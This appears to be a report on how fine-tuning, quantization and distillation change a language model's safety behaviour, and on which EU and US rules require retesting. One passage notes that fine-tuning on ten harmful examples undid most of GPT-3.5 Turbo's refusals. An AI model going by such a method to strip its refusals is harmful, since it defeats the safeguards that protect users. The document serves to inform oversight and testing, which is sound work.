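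A second part of the study looked at how a model's decision on the same business case changes when the prompt assigns it a different role, such as business owner or risk reviewer. An early version of the analysis suggested a deep inconsistency that might justify sending cases to human review. That inconsistency disappeared after Tuan corrected an error in the formula. The remaining differences came from the ordinary effect of changing the prompt or from a question that mixed two separate issues. The practical advice is to standardise the prompt and clarify the question before treating changed answers as a real conflict.

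Tuan discloses having co-founded the company that will sell the model and says the evidence does not establish that the model is safe or ready for use. The study is most useful for showing why a buyer who learns that a model passed its binding gate should ask how many gates there were and what the test could have detected.

### When the provider hosts the customised model

Some companies fine-tune a commercial model on the provider's own platform instead of downloading a model, so the provider can add its own checks. In 2023 OpenAI began screening customers' training data with its moderation tools. By 2025, according to its developer documentation, OpenAI also tested the finished model in 13 categories of harm, each with a pass threshold, and would block a model that failed. Microsoft's documentation for Azure described similar checks on the training data and on the tuned model before deployment.

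Testing the finished model is more useful than screening the training data, because harmless data can also weaken refusals. But a provider's safety categories cover general dangers, not a particular customer's rules. A company that trains downloaded weights gets neither check unless it builds its own.

Providers don't always run every test on the exact model they release. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in December 2024, is unusually clear about this. OpenAI ran some safety tests on the release version, but ran external red teaming and its tests for severe risks on a nearly final checkpoint. Later post-training improved how the model handled formats and instructions, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. That judgment may well have been right, but it was an inference about a changed checkpoint, much like a company's assumption that the 4-bit build of its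 model refuses as often as the 16-bit one.

### Which changes trigger a legal duty?

Regulators differ in how they treat a changed model. The table gives the most likely reading of each of four sets of rules: the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, its rules for high-risk systems, US guidance for banks, and the US scheme for medical devices.

| Rules | Quantization | Fine-tuning | Repeated distillation |
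|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | No new duty | New duties only after very heavy training | Almost never reaches the threshold |
| EU, high-risk systems | New assessment if unplanned and compliance is affected | The same, or if the intended purpose changes | No new assessment for changes planned and assessed at the start |
| US bank guidance on models | Does not cover generative AI | Does not cover generative AI | Does not cover generative AI |
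| US medical devices | New submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The same | No new submission for changes within an authorised plan |

#### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, though its duties then cover only the modification. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that the company becomes a provider if its training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expected that few modifications at the time would reach that level.

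A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $C$ the number of arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so $C$ is about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ and a third of that is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Capital One continued training its enlarged 10-billion-parameter version on about 5 trillion tokens, or roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. A company that did the same and offered the model in the EU would probably exceed the threshold. The estimate is rough, and if the team had trained only the added layers, the total would be close to the limit.

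Most other pipelines use far less computation than the threshold. Simple quantization involves no training. Quantization-aware distillation of an 8-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens, with a teacher of the same size, takes about $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.16% of the threshold. The Act counts the generation of synthetic data as training computation, so the computation used to generate a teacher's answers would probably count too. Even with that included, an update in which a student learns from 25,000 replies of 1,000 tokens, written by a 70-billion-parameter teacher, takes about $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations. If a regulator added all the updates together, it would take about 50,000 of them to reach the threshold.

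Computation is easy to estimate, but it predicts changes in safety behaviour poorly. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, yet it would create no new duties under the Commission's test because it used so little computation.

#### High-risk systems in the EU

The second set of EU rules covers systems rather than models, and its requirements depend on what a system is for. For example, a system that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk, while a chatbot that answers questions about bank accounts generally isn't. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. When they do, a provider will have to assess its system before release and again after a "substantial modification".

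The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Those requirements include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes over the provider's duties.

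This definition fits staged pipelines much better because it depends on a change's effects rather than the resources used to make it. An unplanned 4-bit conversion that made a credit system noticeably less accurate could qualify, even though it involved no training. But the text sets no minimum size for the effect, so it is unclear whether a loss of half a percentage point would count. A company would also have to test the changed system to find out whether the law requires a new assessment, so the paired tests are useful even when no new assessment is required.

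For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation. A company that repeatedly distils its model might use this exemption by describing its update cycle, data sources and tests in the first assessment. It isn't clear whether the exemption covers a model that engineers retrain every month or only systems that update themselves. It is also unclear how precisely the provider must describe future changes. A plan to distil from "the best available teacher", for example, doesn't identify the teacher, and that choice could change the model's behaviour.

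#### US banks

US regulators issued new guidance on banks' models on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends that banks normally validate a model before first using it, and that they time later validation partly by how often and how extensively the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, it should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that customises a vendor's model should document, justify and evaluate its adjustments. The guidance also recommends review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get changes made. Such experts would also be a reasonable choice to decide whether a model is ready for release.

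However, a footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore gives no revalidation rule for a bank that fine-tunes, quantizes or repeatedly distils a chat model, although the Federal Reserve still expects the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls. The guidance is also not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states in its notice *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the new guidance replaces the guidance in use since 2011.

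It is unclear whether the exclusion covers models like NVIDIA's headline sorter, which uses a text-generating network as a classifier. The guidance applies to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, but it doesn't specify whether the underlying network or its use determines if a model counts as generative.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), which uses the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, announced a framework for the agency's bank examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure, not to technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may warrant closer control than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The same 4-bit conversion could therefore call for thorough retesting at one bank and very little at another.

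In its AI framework for banking, the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when updates, prompts or outside suppliers can change a system's behaviour, according to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Continuous distillation fits that description well. But the framework creates no new requirements, and Steptoe notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

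PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli recommends that banks adopt approval procedures for "material changes" and contracts that require suppliers to notify them of such changes, since a supplier may switch the model used in a product. Each bank still has to define a material change, and a definition that counts only new features would miss quantization and routine distillation.

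#### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed scheme for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission if a change could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one.

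In guidance from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their effects on one another. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use.

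A plan could cover repeated distillation if it specified details such as the teacher, the source of new data and the tests each student must pass. Switching to a different teacher would then probably fall outside the plan unless the manufacturer had included that change. A plan could also cover quantization. Without such a plan, the manufacturer has to judge whether quantization could significantly affect safety, and the evidence on 4-bit formats suggests that it shouldn't rule this out.

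The scheme suits staged pipelines better than the other three because it requires a company to commit to its tests before it knows the results, although most company assistants aren't medical devices. The law also guards against a slow decline across products. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved, not a later update.
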